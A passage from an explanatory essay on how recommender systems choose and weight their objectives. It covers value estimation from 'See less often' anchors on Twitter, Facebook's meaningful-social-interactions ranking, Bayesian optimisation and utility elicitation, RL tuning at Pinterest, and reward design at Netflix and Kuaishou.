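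The researchers are cautiously optimistic, noting that parents, teachers and friends constantly influence people's preferences, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self has authority. That is a fair point, but a teacher usually knows the pupil and is accountable to someone, while a feed may be making millions of changes to people's preferences that nobody examines.

### Harm to users and harm to others

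Suppose a platform ranked content by an exact measure of how much each user benefits, on reflection and over a lifetime. The measure would still leave out people whose interests the platform doesn't count, who lack what Seth Baum calls standing. For example, a restaurant owner without an account might lose customers to a false rumour. The platform could correctly measure the satisfaction of readers who enjoyed the rumour and would never have eaten there, but it would not count the owner's loss.

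Economists call such effects externalities, and Stray and colleagues give some less dramatic examples. A recommender may send crowds of visitors to a little-known place, or encourage people to buy products that damage the environment. Externalities can also be good. For example, someone who reads accurate news about an outbreak may avoid infecting people who have never used the app. In each case, the benefit to the user is only part of what matters. Measuring user satisfaction poorly and considering only user satisfaction are therefore separate faults, and correcting the first may do nothing about the second. If reflective users value a feed that harms outsiders, a recommender with a better measure of satisfaction will deliver that feed more reliably.

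Some harms fall on users collectively. Each person may be content to see posts that mock the other side, yet everyone may end up in a more hostile society than they would have chosen. Lerman argues that this is happening because quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so recommenders learn to provoke them. In her account, users' responses then become new training data, and the effects add up across millions of people to produce polarisation and distrust that hardly anyone wanted, even when the predictions about individuals are accurate.

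Lerman's paper proposes a framework and a research agenda but does not test the whole chain. The evidence that Stray and colleagues collected is mixed. In one American study, people who were paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised on political issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left for two weeks became more hostile towards other ethnic groups, apparently because some of them met few members of those groups offline. Such studies compare using a platform with not using it, so they cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of everything else people do there. Polarisation in the United States also began rising decades before social media existed.

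User satisfaction is an incomplete measure of value, even though the evidence about the size of these harms is weak. A designer who cares about people who don't use the app needs some signal of how it affects them, which is hard to find because they leave no clicks and answer no in-app surveys.

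## Learning the weights from one chosen signal

Some user actions are harder to misread than others. A click may come from interest, anger or a slip of the thumb, but someone who presses a button labelled "See less often" probably didn't want what they were shown. Few users press such buttons, so a platform can't rank a feed by the presses alone. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) shows how to use these rare presses to estimate how much value common actions such as clicks indicate, and tries the method on Twitter's notifications. Stray and colleagues describe this study just after claiming that designers must choose a ground-truth signal.

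The method comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life or political ideology. The researcher treats the thing as a hidden variable and specifies how it relates to what people can observe. Here the hidden variable V is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. The aim is to find P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the notification given everything they did with it. A recommender can then use this probability as its objective, in place of a weighted sum of clicks, likes and replies.

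To learn the weights, the designer needs an anchor variable, one behaviour whose relation to value they are willing to assume. Milli and colleagues chose "See less often" and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. With a positive anchor, the designer instead assumes that users nearly always value the items on which they take that action.

### From button presses to value

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then a tenth of those notifications were unvalued, and a reply indicates value with probability 0.9. If they press it on 0.8% of the notifications they click, the figure for a click is 0.6. In general,

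P(V = 1 | behaviour) = 1 − (press rate with that behaviour) / (press rate on unvalued items)

Milli and colleagues do this calculation with a matrix, which also covers anchors that people sometimes use on items they value. Take 1,000 notifications that received a reply, of which n₀ were unvalued and n₁ valued. Users pressed the button on two of them and left it alone on 998, so

998 = 0.98 × n₀ + 1 × n₁

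2 = 0.02 × n₀ + 0 × n₁

The four coefficients form a matrix, and inverting it gives n₀ = 100 and n₁ = 900. The inversion works only if the press rates on valued and unvalued items differ, because otherwise the presses contain no information about value.

The weak point is the 2%, which nobody can observe because nobody knows which notifications were unvalued. If the true figure is 1%, the same presses give 0.8 for a reply and 0.2 for a click. If it is 0.5%, a click gets −0.6, which is impossible, so the data at least rule out some assumptions.

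Replies have a higher value than clicks in every case. If the platform ranks only by this value, the assumed press rate doesn't change the order in this simple set-up, because it scales all the gaps between items by the same factor. It does matter when the platform weighs value against something else, such as advertising revenue, or when an item has to pass a threshold. If the platform sends a notification only when its probability of value is above 0.5, the first assumption would lead it to send one that the user is sure to click, and the second would lead it not to.

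Milli and colleagues get the press rate from a prior, an assumption about what share of notifications people value. They set it at half. If users press the button on 1% of all notifications and never on ones they value, they must press it on 2% of the unvalued half. With a prior of one fifth, the rate would have been 1.25%, and the figure for a click would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.36. They say that the prior "does not matter greatly" because it only rescales the results, which is fair for ranking but less so for deciding whether to send anything.

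### The network and the three assumptions

The simple calculation does not account for how behaviours depend on each other. For example, nobody can reply to a tweet before opening it. Milli and colleagues represent these dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. A variable's parents are the variables that directly affect it.

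A Twitter user could see a notification in the app's notifications tab and click it, or open it from the phone's home screen. They could then favourite, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link or watch a video. Twitter also recorded whether they lingered for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds and whether they then stayed active in the app for a long time. In the tab they could press "See less often", even without clicking first, and they could opt out of home-screen notifications at any time. In the network, value has an arrow to every behaviour except seeing the notification in the tab, which the researchers treat as random because people check the tab for many reasons.

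They make three assumptions about the anchor:

- **It is sensitive to value.** Whatever else a user has done, the chance of a press differs between valued and unvalued notifications. This is the condition for inverting the matrix.
- **It has no children.** Pressing the button doesn't affect any other behaviour in the network. This is plausible because strong feedback is usually the last thing a user gives on an item.
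- **It is independent of its other parents once pressed.** If a user has pressed the button, knowing whether they clicked first says nothing more about value. The assumption would fail if people who press without opening the tweet often do so by accident, while those who press after reading it mean it.

The calculation also depends on how often users click and open valued and unvalued notifications, which nobody can observe either. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users value none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users click 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. The click rate on unvalued notifications is then 7%, and the rate on valued ones must be 13% for the chosen ones to average 10%.

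### What the Twitter data gave

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data covering millions of users and all their interactions with these notifications. They compared three networks. The simplest, naive Bayes, assumes that all the behaviours are independent once value is fixed. The second includes the necessary sequences, such as opening before replying. The full model adds arrows from click and open to the "See less often" button.

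| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without the added arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opts out | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicks in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opens from home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Stays active in the app | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watches the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingers over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Follows a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
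| Replies | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingers over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favourites | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweets | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingers over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quotes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each number is meant to be the probability that a user values a notification, given that behaviour. Probabilities can't be negative, and the negative numbers arise when a network's independence assumptions are wrong, much as the assumed 0.5% press rate gave −0.6. The researchers treat them as zero in their main results. By this test, naive Bayes does very badly and the full model is nearly free of contradictions.

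The full model also accounts for combinations of behaviors. It gives 0.906 when long activity in the app follows opening a notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 when it follows a click in the tab. The latter is slightly less than for a click alone, probably because someone in the tab was already using the app. A weighted sum with a single weight for activity would count it the same in both cases.

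Quoting has a value of 1.0 in every model, which suggests that hardly anyone who quoted a tweet also pressed "See less often." But people often quote a tweet to mock it, and someone enjoying a quarrel has no reason to ask for fewer of them. Replies score 0.932, although Milli and colleagues give the angry reply as an example of engagement without value. The button identifies only what users want less of, so a model anchored to it will count outrage that people seek out as valuable.

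### Why the researchers changed the network

In the second model, most behaviours lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification. A click, for example, lowered it from the prior of 0.5 to 0.316. The researchers thought this couldn't be right. When they investigated, they found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, presumably because they needed to see what it was before judging it. Adding arrows to the model for these two effects raised the figure for a click to 0.652, and the figures for all other behaviours except opting out also rose above 0.5.

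This was partly an ordinary correction, because people press the button more often after a click and a network without the arrow misdescribes the data. A model that ignores this penalises clicks because they give people the chance to complain.

But the researchers looked for the missing arrow because the first results contradicted their view that engagement is usually a good sign, so the final network's agreement with that view isn't an independent test. If the first results had made clicks look better, the arrow might have stayed missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such view has to come from outside the data. This one is mild, but it is still a judgement about what people value.

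Once the arrow makes click a parent of the button, the prior and the two assumed click rates determine the value of a click, and button presses no longer affect it. With the invented rates of 7% and 13%, and half of notifications valued, the value of a click is 13/20, or 0.65. If users valued a fifth of the random notifications instead of none, the rates would be 5% and 15%, and the value would be 0.75. Button presses still help to compare what people do after clicking, for instance by showing that those who reply press the button less often than those who leave. So part of the increase from 0.316 to 0.652 comes from replacing evidence from button presses with an assumption about random notifications.

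### What the designers had to choose

| Choice | In the Twitter study | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | "See less often" | Favourites, or answers to a survey |
| Anchor's link to value | Nobody presses it on a valued notification | A few presses are mistakes |
| Scale of value | Valued or not valued | Several degrees of value |
| Network | Click and open affect the button | Lingering affects it too |
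| Prior | Users value half of all notifications | Users value a fifth |
| Random notifications | Users value none | Users value a fifth |
| Notifications chosen by the algorithm | Users value half | Users value a third |

The last two rows assume that Twitter's existing algorithm was better than chance at finding things people value. Milli and colleagues call this step heuristic and warn that if an algorithm has been trained to get clicks, users may click its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value. A method intended to correct an engagement-driven system would then rely partly on that system's choices to define value.

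Even so, a designer who makes seven explicit assumptions is easier to criticise than one who sets a dozen weights by trial and error. The method also makes it easier to update the weights when the platform changes. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became a weaker sign of interest. An engineer who sets weights by hand has to notice this and guess a new number, while one who uses this method can refit the model to fresh data, as long as the anchor still means what it did.

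### Five kinds of evidence for a measure

Milli and colleagues used the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* to evaluate their measure. The 2014 edition of this handbook lists five kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. The researchers didn't report whether their measure increased engagement, because a measure that is supposed to differ from engagement can't be judged by it.

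Evidence based on content concerns whether a measure's inputs are sufficient. A measure of socio-economic status that includes income but not wealth is incomplete, and so is a measure of value on a platform where users can only click. Fixing the measure of value requires a better interface, because no statistical model can recover what users had no way to express.

Evidence about cognitive processes concerns why people respond as they do. Examiners may ask pupils to think aloud during a reading test, to check that they aren't just picking the longest answer. Twitter users sometimes favourited tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely, so favourites are a less reliable positive anchor than they seem. A designer can learn users' reasons only by talking to them.

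The Twitter study tested only internal structure, which is whether the parts of a measure relate to each other as theory predicts. For example, favourites should indicate value more strongly than clicks, and in the full model they do, at 0.949 against 0.652. But the revised network shows that such a check is only as good as the expectations behind it.

The other two kinds of check use evidence from outside the model. First, just as a new measure of depression should agree with existing ones, a measure of value should predict what users say in surveys about the content they value. It also shouldn't vary with the sex or race of the person who made the content. Second, if a platform adopts the measure and more users complain or leave, the designers have a reason to revise it. Milli and colleagues describe both checks but don't carry them out, so their results show that the method can produce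 a coherent measure at scale, but give little reason to believe that it's the right one.

### Love reactions as an anchor

A later study, *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), does include an outside check. It uses Facebook's "love" reaction as a positive anchor with a value of 1, and assigns each of the other five reactions a value equal to its correlation with love across a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook.

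They also showed that value isn't the only thing that should determine a weight. In their model the best weight for users is proportional to

(how well the behaviour indicates value) / (variance of the prediction)

Suppose the "love" reaction scores 0.9 for value but is hard to predict, with a variance of 3, while another reaction scores 0.6 with a variance of 1. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.3 to 0.6. The less informative reaction gets twice the weight because the platform can predict it more reliably.

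The researchers compared three rankings of popular links from 2017, using these weights, weights based on value alone, and the weights Facebook reportedly used, which made every emoji reaction worth five likes. Their weights produced the most value by their own definition, but they also found less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, though they hadn't aimed for either. This is some evidence that the love anchor captures something worthwhile, at least compared with treating anger and love alike. They tested the rankings on past data, with the same order for every user, so they couldn't measure how people or publishers would respond. The correlations may also partly reflect popularity, since a link that many people see tends to collect more reactions of every kind.

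Milli, Pierson and Garg report that employees usually choose weights by hand, using experiments, surveys and their own judgement. They suggest that simple weights persist because designers can understand them and use them to shape the platform. People may also be better than current models at anticipating how creators will game a signal.

### A hidden value for YouTube Shorts

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor to the Twitter study, a Google model in use on a much larger product, YouTube Shorts. The model likewise treats behaviours as noisy measurements of a hidden value, which it splits into consumption, active engagement and valence (whether the user's reaction was good or bad). Someone who watches and likes a video and someone who watches and dislikes it are similar in consumption and active engagement but differ in valence.

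The model first predicts each behaviour from factors the researchers regard as distortions, such as the video's length, the session so far and how readily the user likes things in general. The hidden value then accounts for whatever those factors don't explain. A like from someone who likes almost everything therefore counts for little.

The data alone don't determine which direction of valence is good, because the model would fit just as well with the scale reversed, much like the reversed explanations of the late-night viewer. Survey answers and negative feedback serve as an anchor that sets the direction. Chang and colleagues trained the model from scratch three times, and liked videos and videos with explicit negative feedback ended up 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence each time.

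In a 14-day experiment, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without significantly worsening the metrics the company wanted to protect. The experiment tested more than internal structure, but YouTube also chose how to measure enjoyment.

The designers decided which behaviours could inform each part of the hidden value, and they left active engagement out of the final score because a tendency to respond isn't evidence of a preference. They also treated video length as a distortion. The model became better at predicting who finishes videos longer than a minute and worse at predicting who finishes shorter ones, and Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that it captures genuine preference. That is reasonable if a short video can be as valuable as a long one, but if ten good minutes are worth more than twenty good seconds, part of the length effect that the model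 removes is real value.

Other recent work takes survey answers as the ground truth. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a satisfaction questionnaire about individual videos, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses questionnaire answers as an approximate truth to measure the bias in satisfaction labels based on behaviour. The first study also compared its questionnaire with users' later behaviour and found a strong correlation. This is somewhat reassuring, but the questionnaire is useful only where it disagrees with behaviour, and a correlation can't show which is right in those cases.

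### Searching for the best weights

Designers can use an anchor to give each behaviour a meaning, then derive the objective from those meanings. With Bayesian optimisation, they instead specify the results they want, and software looks for the weights that produce them.

The method treats the outcome of an experiment as an unknown function of the weights. After each batch of live tests, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the outcome for every possible setting of the weights and how uncertain each estimate is. The next batch tries settings that look promising or whose estimates are very uncertain. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, fitted such a model to 64 live tests of nine parameters in Facebook's News Feed, and it gave good predictions for tests left out of the fitting. Testing every combination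 of just three values per parameter would have taken 19,683 tests.

Each live test may need millions of observations because the effects are small. Letham and Bakshy therefore added a simulator that replays old sessions under new weights and predicts what users would have done. Its results were correlated with those of the live tests but tended to exaggerate the effects, probably because people have limited time and attention to redistribute. The combined model learns how simulated and live results are related, so it can use many easy-to-run simulations to make better predictions from a few live tests.

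*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) reports that Facebook had already run dozens of optimisations of this general kind, on ranking and other systems. A typical goal for the News Feed was to maximise one metric, such as "meaningful interactions", while keeping others within limits. An invented example shows that these limits also settle tradeoffs, though they look like safety rules.

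| Weights | Comments | Time spent | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | +6% | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| L | +2% | −0.4% | +1.0% |
| M | +3% | +1.0% | −1.0% |

Suppose the goal is to maximise comments. If time spent may fall by at most 1%, M wins. If satisfaction also may not fall, L wins. If the limit on time spent is then relaxed to 1.5%, K wins. A limit implies a strange tradeoff, because a loss of time spent doesn't matter up to the limit, and no gain in comments can make up for a loss beyond it. Few managers would say they value time spent this way, but they may find it easier to agree on a limit than on a rate of exchange between time spent and comments.

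### Asking someone to compare results

Utility elicitation is a way to find the rate. Decision-makers often can't write down a formula for how they value several metrics, but they may be able to say which of two results they prefer. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, built this into the search. Their method alternates between running experiments and showing someone pairs of results, some of them hypothetical, and it learns a utility function g from the answers. The person's answers may be inconsistent, so the model gives the chance that they prefer result y₁ to result y₂ as

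Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 × λ))

where λ measures how noisy the answers are and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two results are equally good the chance is 50%, and if they differ by λ it is about 76%.

The questions focus on results that the platform could achieve and that the person is likely to rate highly, so nobody has to choose between two very bad results. In simulations, including one of vehicle design, this method worked better than mapping all the Pareto-efficient options or comparing only the results of finished experiments. It can also handle metrics that people want neither too high nor too low, which might include the number of notifications.

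Lee and colleagues' food-donation study also used pairwise comparisons, but took them from drivers, donors and recipients. In Lin and colleagues' example from internet experiments, a data scientist makes the comparisons. The mathematics works for either, so choosing a company analyst over a panel of users is a decision about whose judgment counts. If several people take part and disagree, someone also has to combine their answers.

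Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such tools were not yet widely used in recommender design. Comparing long lists of metrics is tiring, so *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets decision-makers comment in ordinary language instead. A language model turns the comments into pairwise preferences, from which a Gaussian process learns as before. One remark can settle many comparisons. On benchmark problems with known utility functions, the method did better than conventional elicitation, especially when there was little feedback. But if a manager says that satisfaction "matters more" than time spent, the language model has to guess how much more, and its guess enters the weights unless somebody checks it.

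### Tuning by software agents

Engineers at Pinterest have automated even more of the tuning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained software to pick the weights for each advertising request to maximise a reward that the designers had defined in advance. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) did something similar for Pinterest's home feed in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. They write that there is "no ground-truth 'correct' setting of utility weights", and built the system around that fact.

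It adjusts two weights, one for saving an item and one for viewing related items. Each has seven possible values, which gives 49 combinations. A model trained on randomly chosen combinations predicts how each will affect saves and related views for a particular request, and the system picks the combination with the highest value of

α × (predicted related views) + (1 − α) × (predicted saves)

Varying α from 0 to 1 produces a set of policies. The engineers discard the dominated ones and show the rest to managers, who choose α to suit current priorities. The weights now differ from one request to the next, and successful sessions, one of Pinterest's core metrics, rose by 0.13%. Choosing α, rather than setting the weights, now determines how much a save is worth in related views, and managers can at least see what each choice would give up.

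In other systems, designers make the judgement when they set the constraints. *ACT* (2025) describes software that regularly recomputes the weights so that every protected metric stays within its limit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes an automatic search for weights in which the designers choose settings that improve retention without changing immediate engagement.

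*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that rewrite the recommender's objective at YouTube. The agents, based on Google's Gemini models, analyse user logs, propose new reward functions in code and test the best candidates on live traffic. One agent added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with the site. The new reward function beat the one engineers had written by 0.17% on the main metric for the part of YouTube where it was tested, and by 0.05% on a metric for the whole of YouTube.

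In another case, engineers had spent several months looking for settings that would improve both of these metrics and found none. An agent found one in two weeks by adjusting four parameters. The new setting was better on both metrics, so choosing it required no value judgement between them. Many other disputes about tradeoffs may also have a better option that nobody has found.

Where no such option exists, the agents depend on their instructions. Wang and colleagues note that recommendation has no clear "oracle" for whether users are satisfied, so people give the agents a list of metrics "in order of importance" and limits on how far certain other metrics may move. The order alone doesn't determine whether a 0.1% gain on the first metric justifies a 1% loss on the second. If the engineers don't specify this, the language model has to make the tradeoff whenever it ranks candidates, and the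 engineers who review the results then accept or reject it.

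## What platforms have optimised, and what followed

In 2012, YouTube's engineers changed its recommender's objective from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. YouTube reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term, as Cunningham and colleagues recount. YouTube judged the change by retention and kept it, whereas an engineer who took clicks as the ground truth would have called it a failure and reversed it.

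A company's statement is fairly good evidence of what it set its recommender to maximise, but weaker evidence that viewers benefited. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues warned that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. They found that designers usually notice a problem, find a way to label examples of it, and adjust the ranking to show fewer of them. To reduce clickbait, Yahoo and Facebook used the time people spent on a page before returning to the feed, and Facebook later trained a classifier on examples that people had labelled. This approach has worked for several problems, but only after designers noticed them, so it favours problems that affect designers and the people they know.

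### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its recommenders to promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which Stray and colleagues call an explicit proxy for well-being. The idea was that people benefit more from exchanges with each other than from passive scrolling, so the new formula gave extra weight to signs of such exchanges. An emoji reaction, for example, reportedly counted as much as five likes. Replies also seem to have counted heavily, because the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen saw a close resemblance to a formula Twitter published in 2023, in which replies were the most important signal. NYU CSMaP noted that he called Twitter's formula "very similar to MSI".

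Facebook kept some users on the old ranking for comparison, and leaked company documents give some of the results. In a 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% (for example, from 20% of users to 20.1%). Other measures barely moved, including whether users thought the feed showed them people who were important to them, which was close to the purpose of the new objective. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without the changes for six months.

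If the survey had equal numbers in each group, it could probably have detected a tiny average difference, about 0.02 standard deviations. So the new ranking is unlikely to have made its users much happier or unhappier on average than the comparison group. But an average can hide a larger effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. YouTube once changed its recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, instead of lowering the average.

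The comparison also misses anything that affected both groups. If a newspaper wrote angrier headlines because the new formula rewarded comments, users who still had the old ranking would have seen those headlines too. Publishers do report reacting to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users can't capture.

### What the formula rewarded

Most harms that people attribute to MSI concern this effect on what circulated. In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were much more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system. The same year, Allen found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular Facebook pages for groups such as African Americans and Christians. Their main tactic was to copy material that had already attracted a lot of engagement. Leaked analyses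 also found that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be of low quality.

These documents are valuable because employees wrote them to inform decisions, not to persuade the public. But they mostly describe what correlates with engagement, and don't compare Facebook with and without MSI. The problem also predates MSI. In 2016, BuzzFeed found that half of the most engaging Facebook posts about that year's US election were misinformation.

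Even the link between engagement and low quality is hard to establish, because analysts often have data only on posts that the platform chose to show. Suppose engagement and quality were unrelated, and a post appeared only if its scores for the two added up to at least 10. A post with an engagement score of 3 would need a quality score of at least 7 to appear, while one with an engagement score of 9 would need only 1. So among the posts that people saw, the more engaging ones would be worse on average, just because of how posts were selected. Staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop knew about this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship, especially for posts that spread through long chains of shares.

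In 2021 Facebook stopped giving "civic" posts, which are mostly about politics, any credit for predicted comments or shares. Suppose a like is worth 1 and a comment 10. A political post with a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment scores 0.85, and a family photo with chances of 20% and 3% scores 0.50. Without credit for comments, the political post drops to 0.05 and the photo stays at 0.50. The model's predictions are the same, but Facebook's managers have decided to stop treating comments on political posts as a sign of value. They also have to define politics, because a post about a school closure now scores very differently depending on whether it counts as political. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked civic and health content.

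### When the early result is wrong

YouTube once lowered the ranking scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down by 0.5%. Within three months it had recovered, and it later exceeded the comparison group's.

In roughly the opposite experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The most important missing terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

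| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the comparison group's |
| Facebook removes quality terms for some users | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

A platform that decided after a month would have reached the wrong conclusion in both cases, even if it cared only about activity. Most launch tests are shorter than a month. A likely explanation for both reversals is that people click on trashy items when they see them but gradually learn that the feed isn't worth opening. The results don't establish this, and the evidence for them is weaker than the table suggests. The YouTube figures come from an executive's account in a business book, and Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's two-year result from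 a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't give its size.

Experiments at both Facebook and Twitter found that people used the platform less when their feeds were closer to chronological order. In 2018 Facebook gave some users such a feed, and their time on the site fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Both experiments compare a mostly chronological feed with the platform's complete ranking system, which also includes quality terms. They therefore don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, although they are often cited as evidence that it keeps people on a platform. In Twitter's chronological group, the share of posts that were "marginally abusive" was about 8% larger, so some of the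 advantage of ranking may come from filtering out such posts.

### How long is long enough?

A longer experiment measures more of a change's later effects, but it can't determine how much they matter compared with earlier ones. Suppose a change lowers watch time by 0.5% for ten weeks and then raises it by 0.2% permanently. The gains take 25 weeks to make up for the losses. A manager with a quarterly target would reject the change, and one with an annual target would accept it. If the company valued each week's viewing 4% less than the previous week's, it should reject the change even though the gains are permanent.

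The three disagree about how to weigh this month against next year, even if they agree on every number in the forecast. The right answer may also differ between the company and its users. A start-up that needs to show growth before its money runs out has reason to be impatient, but its users may have no reason to prefer a good feed this month to one next year.

The company must also decide what to count as coming back. It could count monthly users, daily users or sessions, and these can move in opposite directions. If a change leads 100 daily users to skip one day a week, and brings back ten people who now open the app once a month, monthly users rise by ten while daily users fall by about 14 on average. A calmer feed might have this effect, and whether it counts as an improvement depends on the measure the company chose beforehand.

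All of these measures have an advantage over clicks, because clickbait that drives people away eventually lowers the score. But a compulsive gambler who keeps returning still counts as a success, and a job-seeker who leaves after finding work counts as a loss.

### Why nobody knows the weights that maximise retention

The lack of an agreed way to find the weights that maximise retention is easier to understand with some numbers.

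An experiment gives the most trustworthy answer, but the effects are small. Suppose 60% of users open an app on a given day, and new weights would raise this to 60.1%. By the standard formula, a test needs nearly four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing every combination of three values for each of five weights would take 243 groups, or more than 900 million people. Analysts can reduce these numbers by averaging each person's activity over many days and adjusting for their past habits, and Bayesian optimisation would cut the number of combinations to test. Even so, each test has to run until retention has had time to change, which the examples above suggest may take months or years. By then, the app, its users and their posts will have changed.

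The alternative is to check existing records for the actions people took before they came back. The records are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from those who don't. Here is an invented example in which commenting has no effect on anyone.

| | Keen users | Casual users | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who comment | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Commenters who return | 90% | 50% | 83% |
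| Others who return | 90% | 50% | 64% |

An analyst who looks only at the last column will think that a comment raises the chance of a return by 19 percentage points, and will give comments a large weight. In this case the analyst can fix the mistake by comparing keen users with other keen users. Real users also differ in ways the platform can't observe, such as how much free time they have or whether their friends have just joined, and no amount of data on the visible differences will correct for those.

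Without a good estimate, engineers rely on experience. People at the workshop thought that retention depended more on longer and more deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, than on quick ones. These rules of thumb are useful, but they don't show how many likes a bookmark should count for.

### Netflix's rewards for long-term value

Recommenders built on large language models have not solved the problem. Netflix's GenRec (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) turns a member's viewing history into text, and a language model trained on Netflix's data uses that text to score every title in the catalogue. The system's stated goal is long-term "member utility", a proxy for satisfaction and retention.

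Li and colleagues write that true long-term measures are too "noisy and delayed" to train on. They use separate reward models that estimate how strongly something a member does now goes with good outcomes later. The models give more credit to viewing that seems to bring people back, leads them to explore more of the catalogue or begins a lasting interest. Each reward sets how much one past event counts in training. If a weekend spent finishing a series gets a reward of 0.6, and a first film in an unfamiliar genre gets 1.5, the ranker learns two and a half times as much from the film. (These numbers are invented.)

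This is a sensible way to train a ranker before the long-term results are known. But the rewards come from historical data, so they are open to the same error as the invented table of commenters. Members who explore widely may be film enthusiasts who would have kept their subscriptions anyway. Netflix's engineers also chose to encourage exploration, though a member who only wants to watch the same comedy every night may be happy doing so.

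Other rewards more directly serve business goals, such as giving each type of content a fair amount of exposure. They shift recommendations between films, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and older titles. Li and colleagues warn that, without rewards, a model trained on raw viewing records might favour binge-watching over discovery, or videos over games. Favouring videos over games is a fault only if Netflix wants people to play more games than they currently choose to.

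In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core metric by 0.006% compared with the existing ranker, which engineers had tuned for years. The gain was small but statistically significant. The test compared two complete rankers, so we can't tell from it how much the rewards contributed. Li and colleagues also report gains on long-term metrics, but at about four weeks, Facebook users whose ranking had fewer quality terms still looked more active than everyone else.

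### Weights written by hand

Engineering papers are the best evidence of where people make the tradeoffs in a recommender system, because other engineers need to know which numbers a model learns and which its designers set. Two papers from 2026 are unusually clear about this.

*ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) describes a system from the personal finance company Credit Karma that orders a short list of items. It scores a list by multiplying each item's value by the chance that the user reaches that item, then adding the results. If a fifth of the remaining users leave after each item, the third item counts for 64% of its value. An item's value is the usual weighted sum of predictions, here for objectives such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Each weight is a "manually specified business importance weight".

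The system also learns some weights itself during training, to balance objectives such as predicting likes and watch time. It automatically gives less weight to objectives that are noisier and harder to predict. Yan and Li keep these weights separate from the business weights. Data can show that likes are harder to predict than watch time, but it can't show that they are worth less.

Yan and Li tested the system only on past data, with all the business weights set equal. Equal weights can still favour one objective, because their effect depends on the units. Watch time measured in seconds counts sixty times as much as it would in minutes. The tests show that the method can order lists well once somebody has supplied the weights, but they don't show what the weights should be.

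The other paper, *Once Generated, Ranked* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gives numbers. It describes a system for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. The system composes a set of five videos at once, and its designers trained it partly with a fixed reward for what users did with each video.

| What the user does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Likes the video | +0.20 |
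| Watches to the end | +0.15 |
| Shares it | +0.15 |
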